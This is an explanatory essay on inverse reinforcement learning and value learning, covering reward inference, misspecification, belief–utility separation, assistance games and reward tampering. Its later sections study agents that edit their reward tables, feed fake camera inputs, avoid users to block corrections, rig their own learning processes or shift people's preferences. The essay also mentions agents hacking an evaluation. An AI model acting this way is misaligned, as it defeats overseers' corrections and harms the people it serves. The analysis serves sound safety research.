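Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about the planner. Their observer knows the environment and a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They treat the person as a pair $(f, R)$, where $R$ is a reward and the planner $f$ is any function that turns rewards into policies. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $f(R) = \pi$.

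At least three quite different couriers always take the four-step corridor:

| Planner | Reward | Why the courier takes the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 10 for delivering, −3 for entering the garden | 7.29 is more than 6 |
| Minimises the return | −10 for delivering, 3 for entering the garden | −7.29 is less than −6 |
| Takes the corridor out of habit | 0 for everything | The planner ignores the reward |

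A robot that tried to help by maximising the courier's reward would keep off the grass in the first case. In the second, it would cross the garden and avoid delivering if it could. In the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores its input and always returns the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an observer who has to act without knowing the reward. Whatever the observer does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if one option is worth 1 and the other −1, choosing the wrong one loses 2, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average.

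More observations don't remove the problem. Suppose builders lengthen the corridor, and the courier keeps using it at five steps but switches to the garden at six. If we know the courier plans perfectly, the switch narrows the penalty to between 2.44 and 3.10. The switch also rules out a habit of always taking the corridor. But it doesn't rule out a habit of taking corridors of up to five steps, or a minimiser with the opposite reward, which switches routes exactly when the maximiser does.

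### Why simple explanations don't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, so a short addition turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of three unwanted pairs, so these are all close to the minimum length. The first combines a reward of zero with the habitual planner, which produces the same policy whatever the reward. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and its planner maximises only the immediate reward. The third negates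 that reward and has the planner minimise it.

The intended pair of planner and reward is probably longer. It has to describe a person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect with wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so choosing one description adds information that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the intended pair is longer as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a language with human psychology built in might make the intended pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, but the term has no settled definition.

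Their result about opposite rewards requires weaker assumptions. Given the intended planner and reward, a program can produce a reward-minimising planner paired with the opposite reward by adding two minus signs. In any language where this adds little to the program's length, we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from what they most want to avoid. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

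### Stating the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about what people want, or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. People make these assumptions about each other all the time. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand.

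A designer who states no assumption usually ends up using one anyway, often that people want whatever they choose. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a video service to show what this can cost. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos, and the user watches it to the end with probability

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the video's distance from the user's tastes and $\Delta_p$ its distance from the tricks that work on that user, such as cliffhangers. The two distances have the same effect, so a finished video doesn't reveal whether the user liked it or fell for it. A system that knew both and picked the video most likely to be finished succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users worse off by about 2.4 than if they had done something else. One that picked the video closest to their tastes succeeded only 46% of the time and left them about 3 better off. The sizes depend on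 a scale that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the example shows that maximising what people watch can differ from giving them what they like.

### Learning a person's biases

One reply is to watch people in tasks where we already know what they want. Suppose the courier gets a large bonus for using the garden on Tuesdays, and we know the courier wants it. If the courier then goes through the garden on Tuesdays, that rules out both the minimiser and the simple habit.

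*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this with twelve simulated people on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One planned perfectly. Five had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead, giving in to nearby temptations or underestimating the risk of slipping. The others were the same six with Boltzmann-style random errors added.

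The algorithm saw 8,000 policies. In the version with known rewards, it used 7,000 of them to train a neural network to imitate the person's planner. It then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the other 1,000. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward the plan earned:

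| Method | Five biased people | The same five with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86% | 55% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
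| Near-exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 95% | 56% | 72% |

The no-free-lunch theorem accounts for the 3%. Because nothing constrained the planner to behave rationally, the algorithm could explain the policies with rewards that had little relation to the true ones.

Learning the planner helped most when people also made random errors. For the five biased people who didn't, the learned planner did no better than a network that assumed perfect planning, and worse than a near-exact planner with the same wrong assumption. The network's inaccuracy did more harm than the bias it was meant to correct. Better networks might fix this, but the method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that somebody knows what the person wanted in 7,000 of them. A system like Gorman and Armstrong's video service could also use knowledge of people's biases to exploit them.

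### How much a wrong planner model matters

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so the practical question is how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes are harmless, given unlimited data:

- If the observer assumes perfect planning, no mistake about the planner is guaranteed to be harmless.
- If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies for anyone who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. It ranks *all* policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though β can be wrong.
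- If the observer assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the ranking is right only if the size of the bonus is the sole mistake.

In the courier's case, changing β from 1 to 2 lowered the inferred penalty, but the corridor was the better route in that building with either value. Using the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities isn't guaranteed to be harmless under any of these models.

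*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's model of the planner is wrong. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two rewards chosen at random are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

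The reason is a form of potential-based shaping. Suppose the courier discounts by 0.90 but the observer assumes 0.89. One possible courier has the familiar reward, −3 for entering the garden and 10 for delivering. Another gets 897 for entering the garden and −990 for the step from there to the door. With a discount factor of 0.90, both value the garden route at 6 and take the corridor. With 0.89, the corridor is still better under the familiar reward, by 7.05 to 5.9, but the garden route is worth 15.9 under the second reward. Any reward the observer infers from the trips will rank the routes wrongly for at least one of these couriers.

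Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the reward, but their proof invents a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the data. They then assume that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under a precise version of this condition, with a constant $c$ for its strength,

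$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of the person}$$

where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues report that small modelling errors caused only small reward errors in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including a test with human players. But they also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the smoothness condition, and their proof assumes that the data would single out one reward if the model were right.

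The pessimistic theorems cover the worst case over all possible rewards. IRL is unlikely to be applied to anyone like the courier who loves stepping into gardens and hates arriving. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards makes better guarantees possible. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one step in the whole environment carries a reward. But excluding rewards is another assumption about what people want, and the guarantees hold only if the true reward is among those that remain.

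### Beliefs and utilities

A mistake about transition probabilities can distort the inferred reward because choices depend on probabilities multiplied by values. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where trying to step right moves a person right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they have the same effect on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

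Decision theorists faced the same problem when they tried to infer beliefs from choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage considered preferences among acts, each of which gives an outcome for every state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined this condition in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990).

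Suppose the courier chooses among options that give $x$ hot meals if it rains and $y$ if it stays dry. One possible courier thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, but values a meal at 2 in the rain and 1 in the dry. Another thinks that rain has a probability of 2/3 and values a meal at 1.5 in any weather. Their expected utilities are

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2x + \tfrac12 \cdot 1y = x + \tfrac{y}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac23 \cdot 1.5x + \tfrac13 \cdot 1.5y = x + \tfrac{y}{2}$$

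so they make identical choices for every $x$ and $y$. Savage's theorem assigns both of them a probability of 2/3 for rain, which is wrong about the courier who wants meals more when it rains. His axioms don't exclude that courier. They require only that preferences between outcomes don't reverse from one state to another, and both couriers always want more meals.

In a simplified version of an example from Schervish and colleagues, a dollar buys 100 yen in state A and 200 yen in state B. Someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in A and winning a dollar in B. If dollars are worth the same to them in both states, they must think A and B equally likely. But this also means they are indifferent between winning 100 yen in A and winning 200 yen in B. If yen are worth the same to them in both states, they must think A twice as likely as B. Their choices don't show which currency to treat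 as constant in value.

Treating "a meal in the rain" and "a meal in the dry" as different outcomes might avoid this. But Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over acts that give the same outcome in every state, and there must be one such act for each outcome. One of these acts would provide a meal in the rain even when it is dry.

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removes the need for such impossible acts. In his theory, people rank propositions, such as "it rains and I get a meal". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem, but it leaves even the probabilities open. Set the desirability of a certain truth at 0. If probabilities $P$ and desirabilities $d$ fit someone's ranking, so do

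$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[1 + c\,d(A)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad d'(A) = \frac{d(A)}{1 + c\,d(A)}$$

for any constant $c$ that keeps the brackets positive. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 1/2, with desirabilities 1 and −1. With $c$ = 1/3, rain has a probability of 2/3 and a desirability of 0.75, while dry weather has 1/3 and −1.5. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, because $d'$ rises whenever $d$ does. Describing outcomes in full therefore doesn't separate belief from value. The probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, or if we also know which propositions the person thinks more likely, as James Joyce proposed in 1999. That is information about beliefs beyond the person's preferences.

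### A separation that behaviour doesn't show

These results are all consistent with people having rewards, and with planners and rewards being separate parts of an agent. An engineer who inspects the delivery robot's program finds a reward table in one place and value iteration in another. But someone who sees only the robot's policy can't distinguish it from a robot that minimises the negated reward, or from one that has just a list of actions and no reward. To infer the reward, that observer needs information about the planner from a source other than the robot's behaviour.

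One possible source of further information is the agent's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call.

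If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calls when the odds she calculates from the cards are above one half, or when the odds she judges from Bob's manner are below one half. We would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. If Alice were human, we would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain without any labels.

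## What if the agent can change the reward or what it learns about it?

In an MDP, no action can alter the reward function $R$, because actions change only the state and $R$ is not part of the state. But a working robot needs a physical copy of the function. Someone stores the reward table on a computer, connects sensors that report deliveries, and perhaps leaves a way to send corrections. The computer, the sensors and the people who send corrections are all part of the robot's environment, so its actions may affect them.

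*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models an agent whose actions can change the settings of its reward function as well as the state. $\Theta_*$ is the settings the designer intends, and $\Theta_t$ is the settings installed at step $t$. The designer wants a high total of $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, but the agent receives $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$.

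Suppose the delivery robot's reward table is on a terminal in the depot, and a camera at the customer's door detects deliveries. The robot tampers with the reward *function* if it edits the table to set the reward for a delivery to 1,000. It tampers with the function's *inputs* if it leaves the table alone and inserts an old picture of a delivered parcel into the camera feed. The simulated car that stopped on the slip road to keep the average speed high tampered with neither. Its reward function and sensors worked as built, but the function rewarded the wrong thing.

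### Planning with the current reward

If editing the table takes one step, a robot that maximises the reward it will receive should edit first. Delivering through the garden would then pay 0.9² × 1,000 = 810, compared with 9 for an honest delivery. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step $k$, the agent scores every imagined future with the reward function installed at that moment:

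$$\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{it maximises}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Under the current table, a delivery is worth 10 whether or not the robot edits the entry, so editing wastes a step and lowers the return from 9 to 8.1. The remedy depends on keeping the reward separate from the planner, as a function that the planner can apply to imagined states. An agent that only predicts an incoming reward signal can't use this remedy, because it would correctly predict a large signal after the edit. Murphy describes reward both as a signal from outside and as something the agent computes. The distinction doesn't matter in a fixed MDP, but it matters when the agent can edit the reward.

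The remedy does not settle how the agent should treat later changes to its reward. Suppose the garden has no penalty today, but the designer will add a penalty of 3 overnight. Tomorrow the robot will then take the corridor and earn 7.29 by today's table instead of 9. A robot that foresees this has a reason to unplug the network cable if doing so reduces tomorrow's return by less than 1.71. Everitt and colleagues call such agents *TI-considering* (TI stands for time-inconsistency). A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward will govern all its future actions. It expects 9 tomorrow with or without the update, so it has no reason to unplug the cable.

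Everitt and colleagues work out how each design would behave in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the installed settings start out reversed. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on that setting's square. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings.

| Agent | Reward settings | What it gathers |
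|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | It sets both to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward, TI-considering | It avoids the user and leaves the settings wrong | Rocks |
| Uses its current reward, TI-ignoring | It passes the user, who corrects them | Diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent does best here, but its indifference has drawbacks. It might spend a morning pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend the afternoon pushing them out again. It also has no reason to protect its reward from accidents. If the shortest route runs over the network cable, the robot won't take a longer one to avoid it.

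The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold outside a grid. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on states of the world, not on which reward function is installed. For the TI-considering agent, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the installed function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

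### Faking the inputs

Planning with the current reward does not stop an agent from getting reward through false inputs. The robot's table gives reward when the camera reports a delivery, and the old picture makes the camera report one when nothing has been delivered.

Everitt and colleagues consider two solutions. The first is a reward that depends on everything the agent has done and observed, and is given only if the agent has followed one particular policy that completes the task. But a designer who knows that policy could simply install it. The second, more practical solution, proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. A robot with an accurate model can play back the picture and still assign a high probability to the parcel being on board, so it gets no reward for the trick.

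A belief-based reward depends on how the agent represents its beliefs. One version of the robot's model might represent 90% confidence that the parcel was delivered as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would then favour keeping the parcel. The designer has to write the reward in terms of the planner's own representation of the world and revise it when that representation changes, so this kind of reward is clearly not independent of the planner.

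*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in a July 2026 hacking incident seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how their evaluation was scored.

### When people's preferences change

Many systems get their rewards from people's reactions, which an agent can change without tampering with a computer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward MDP*, which adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change θ as well as the state of the world, and the reward for the same step can depend on θ.

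In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values each showing at −100. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each showing at 100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state, that he starts in his natural state, and that the system acts three times. Showing him the theories every time is worth −300 by his natural preferences and 300 by his altered ones. If each showing counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

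Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | What counts | What the system does to Bob | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His preferences at each step | Converts him | Pays for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | His preferences at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | His preferences at the start | Nothing | Locks in the preferences he started with |
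| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had without the system | Nothing | Can't help him improve on those preferences, and may still influence him |
| Constrained real-time | His preferences at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step alone | Nothing | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays at once |
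| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All preferences he could come to have; none may rate the result below inaction | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

(ParetoUD also requires that no other permitted policy be better by some of those preferences and at least as good by the rest.)

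Initial reward is the closest equivalent to planning with the current reward function, and Carroll and colleagues list earlier work by Everitt and colleagues under it. It protects Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him the material, and if he loses interest by chance, it converts him again.

Optimizing for a person's initial reward can also change that person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and continues to do so after he comes to dislike it. The system has no incentive to change his preferences, but they change as a side effect of doing what he asked for.

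Planning fewer steps ahead isn't a general solution either. Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead has no incentive to do it. But clickbait raises a reader's engagement immediately and reduces trust in the publisher later, so in that case the short-sighted system has the incentive.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. If the system were giving Bob swimming lessons, which he dreads at first and later loves, many people would want it to carry on. A designer who adds θ to the state can write several of these objectives as ordinary rewards. That technically helps with sufficiency, but the designer still can't tell from the states or the numbers which objective to write. The examples are tiny, and they assume the designer knows all of Bob's possible preferences and how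 they change. That assumption arguably strengthens the conclusion, because the eight objectives conflict even with perfect information.

### The case for learning and planning together

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm usually infers a reward first, and a separate planner then maximises it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, combines these stages in what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot treats the reward as a hidden fact about the world and plans using probabilities over what it might be. Finding the best pair of policies for the human and robot then reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information.

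In this game, the human can sometimes do better by teaching the robot than by acting as if alone. A courier who just takes the corridor shows that the garden penalty is at least 1.71. Pointing out the flower beds first may be worth the delay, because the robot then learns more for later trips.

The robot can work out what a question is worth. Suppose it thinks the garden penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Without asking, it should take the corridor, which is worth 7.29, because the garden is worth only 6 on average. If it knew the penalty, it would get 9 in one case and 7.29 in the other, or 8.145 on average, so the answer is worth 0.855. If the possible penalties were 3 and 6, it would take the corridor either way, so the answer would be worth nothing. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) says that an advantage of learning while assisting is that the assistant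 reduces the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

Rohin Shah and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that merging the two stages lets an agent act in useful ways that it couldn't if it learned first and acted afterwards. For example, it can do what will be useful in any case while it waits to learn the rest. If the parcel takes one step to load, and the gardener will be back after one step to say whether the penalty is 0 or 6, the agent can load the parcel while it waits.

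| Robot | What it does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | Loads the parcel and takes the corridor | 6.56 |
| Learns the reward, then acts | Waits for the answer, loads the parcel and takes the better route | 6.60 |
| Plans and learns together | Loads the parcel while waiting, then takes the better route | 7.33 |

A designer could get the same result from the two-stage robot by telling it to load before the learning stage begins. But the designer would then be doing part of the planning, by working out which actions are useful under every possible reward.

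For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve at a realistic size. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used about ten or fewer possible reward settings. Its game, in which an assistant helps someone build in Minecraft, has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games through search and self-play, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. The resulting assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by model-free reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

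*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They measure performance by *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the two players received and the reward the best joint policies would have received in hindsight.

*AssistanceZero* also claims that assistance games remove the incentive for deception found in systems trained on people's ratings. An assistant can raise its rating by misleading the rater, but its score in an assistance game depends on the person's actual goal. This is true of the mathematical game, but in practice the assistant has to infer that goal from the person's behavior and can get it wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. An assistant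 that treated their choices as nearly optimal sometimes left them worse off than having no assistant.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar assessment of agents that treat the intended reward as a hidden fact. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible, because under their assumptions its only reason to affect the user's feedback is to make it more informative. It could still interrogate the user forcefully. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship, which brings back the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring rewards from behaviour. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

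### Steering what the agent learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how learning a reward function while acting can go wrong. In its example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting whichever reward function that parent names. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because it is easier to succeed in banking.

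If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother gives a reward of 10 and asking the father gives 1. A child who maximises the reward it ends up with will ask the mother. It learns nothing by asking, and in effect it has chosen its own goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. After any history $h$, let $\bar R_h$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the process gives them. The process is unriggable if

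$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R_h$$

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point the agent has reached. With the two known answers, the sum is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if it asks the father, so the process is riggable.

A stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. Here the facts about the environment settle how likely each reward function is, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. Whether the child's process meets either condition depends on what the child believes about the parents:

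| What the child believes | Average result of asking either parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Depends on which parent it asks | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |

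If the parents answer independently, they may disagree. The child's career then depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world makes one career correct. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that already existed.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a program that will play chess as white or black, as decided by a coin toss, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. The average reward function is the same whether or not it swaps them, half "white wins" and half "black wins". But after a swap the program earns its reward by losing, which is much easier, so it makes the swap.

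A riggable process can even lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would give more reward under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never involves such a guaranteed sacrifice.

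The agent may also avoid learning which reward function is correct. In a grid-world version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, it treats banker and doctor as equally likely to be correct. It therefore goes to the banker's money without asking, for an apparent return of 4.9 (half of 10, minus a penalty of 0.1 for moving). Under the doctor's reward function, its return is −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

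These results count against only some ways of merging learning with planning. An assistance game with a fixed hidden reward is uninfluenceable, because the human's actions are evidence about the reward and don't create it. The child's process is riggable because a parent's answer *makes* a career correct. An assistance game therefore requires the person's goal to be a fact that the assistant can't change. That seems true of the plan for a Minecraft house. It is much less true of Bob's goal, because what he wants depends on what the system shows him.

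A counterfactual is one way to create such a fact. The agent can't rig Bostrom's envelope if someone sealed it an hour ago, but if the message is yet to be written, the agent could write its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the agent to maximise the reward that people *would have* written if they had never turned it on. Writing its own message then achieves nothing. In their grid world, an agent with a counterfactual rule goes directly to the right career without asking pointless questions. But the agent has to predict events that never happened, and Everitt and colleagues note that it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case.

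Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. To prevent this, the designer has to settle in advance what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This fixes the rule for learning the reward, if not the reward itself, before planning begins. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent plans to learn about its reward but ignores future changes to the learning rule when planning. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the rule with one that always returns the currently installed reward, and the agent gains nothing by resisting, but the user still has to notice the problem in time.

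## Do agents that learn keep their goals separate from their plans?

The delivery robot could gain by editing its reward table only because its planner reads the table. Many trained systems have no such table. A developer uses the reward to adjust a neural network during training, then installs only the network. A robot built this way may cross the garden every morning without storing a reward value for deliveries. Editing the reward function afterwards does not change the robot's behavior unless training resumes.

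### What happens when the reward changes

A *model-based* agent keeps a model of its environment and works out the value of each action when it has to choose, for example by value iteration. A *model-free* agent has no model. It stores a value for each action, or just a policy, and updates what it has stored after each experience, as in Q-learning. Programs such as AlphaZero search some moves ahead with a model, then score the positions they reach with a value function learned in training.

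Suppose three delivery robots, one of each kind, have learned to use the garden with no penalty in force. The two that learn values move a stored value a tenth of the way towards each new observation. The gardener now asks for a penalty of 3, either on entering the garden or on the step from the garden to the customer's door. Either penalty makes the corridor the better route. The table shows how many more times each robot crosses the garden before it switches:

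| Robot | Penalty on entering | Penalty on the step to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to the end with the new reward | 0 | 0 |
| Looks one step ahead with the new reward, then uses learned values | 0 | 10 |
| Uses stored action values alone | 9 | 21 |

The one-step robot takes account of a penalty on entering the garden, because that step falls within its search. The later penalty falls outside the search, so the robot starts with the garden's old value of 10 and needs ten crossings to bring it below 8.1. The robot with stored action values starts with 9 for entering the garden and needs nine crossings to bring this below the corridor's 7.29. When the penalty comes a step later, the garden's own value has to fall first, which slows the correction further. If learning stopped when the developer installed the robots, neither would make these late switches.

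### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, on animals. They train an animal to work for a food, make the food less attractive in a separate setting, and then let the animal work again without delivering any food. Withholding the food prevents the animal from learning during the test that the work now leads to something it dislikes. If it works less at once, its behaviour depends on what the food is worth to it now. If it works as hard as before, psychologists call the behaviour a habit.

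Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets and then paired the pellets with illness (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981). The rats pressed less, which suggests they were working for the pellets and not just repeating a movement.

Rats can also fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, researchers taught rats to press a different lever for each of two signals to earn food pellets. They then made one group ill with lithium chloride and gave the other a harmless salt. The first group developed an aversion to the pellets, but when the signals came without pellets, both groups pressed the correct lever about equally often. The first group pressed less than the other only once pellets were delivered again, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand such experiments. In *Habitual Preference for the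 Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that learned to associate saccharin with illness cut their intake from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, but when no reward followed, they still pressed the saccharin lever as much as untreated rats did.

An animal can change what it wants without changing what it does. Whether its wants and actions are separate seems to depend on the task and the training. An animal that presses less but doesn't stop may be acting partly from habit.

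Passing the test also doesn't prove that an agent plans from scratch. An agent with a successor representation, the stored table of discounted visits, can pass immediately by multiplying its old visits by the new rewards. It fails when the map changes, because its stored visits are wrong for the new map. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this difference to test people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*.

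In their first experiment, 58 participants learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second image onwards, with either the final rewards swapped or the links between the second and third images swapped. Both changes had the same effect on the value of the two starting images, which participants didn't see again until the researchers asked which they preferred. A full planner should adjust equally well to both changes, and an agent with only stored values should adjust to neither.

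Participants adjusted to both changes, but more to swapped rewards than to swapped links. The average difference between the two was 2.89 times its standard error (a measure of how far chance might move an average). Compared with games in which nothing changed, preferences shifted by 10.14 standard errors when the rewards were swapped and 9.05 when the links were swapped. Participants also took longer to answer after the links had swapped. Momennejad and colleagues explain the pattern as a mixture of stored visits and fresh planning. On that account, people keep rewards somewhat separate from the rest of what they know, but they do part of their planning in advance, and that part goes out of date when the world changes.

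### What reward does in training

The goal is harder to locate in a trained neural network. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people who expect trained agents to seek reward have misunderstood what reward does. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In the methods he has in mind, which adjust a policy directly, reward is a number that determines how training changes the network.

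His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its own network, it has no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to clear rubbish and doing so might weaken it.

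Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that want reward, want to reach the goal, or want red things all get the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over another. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people still use contraception.

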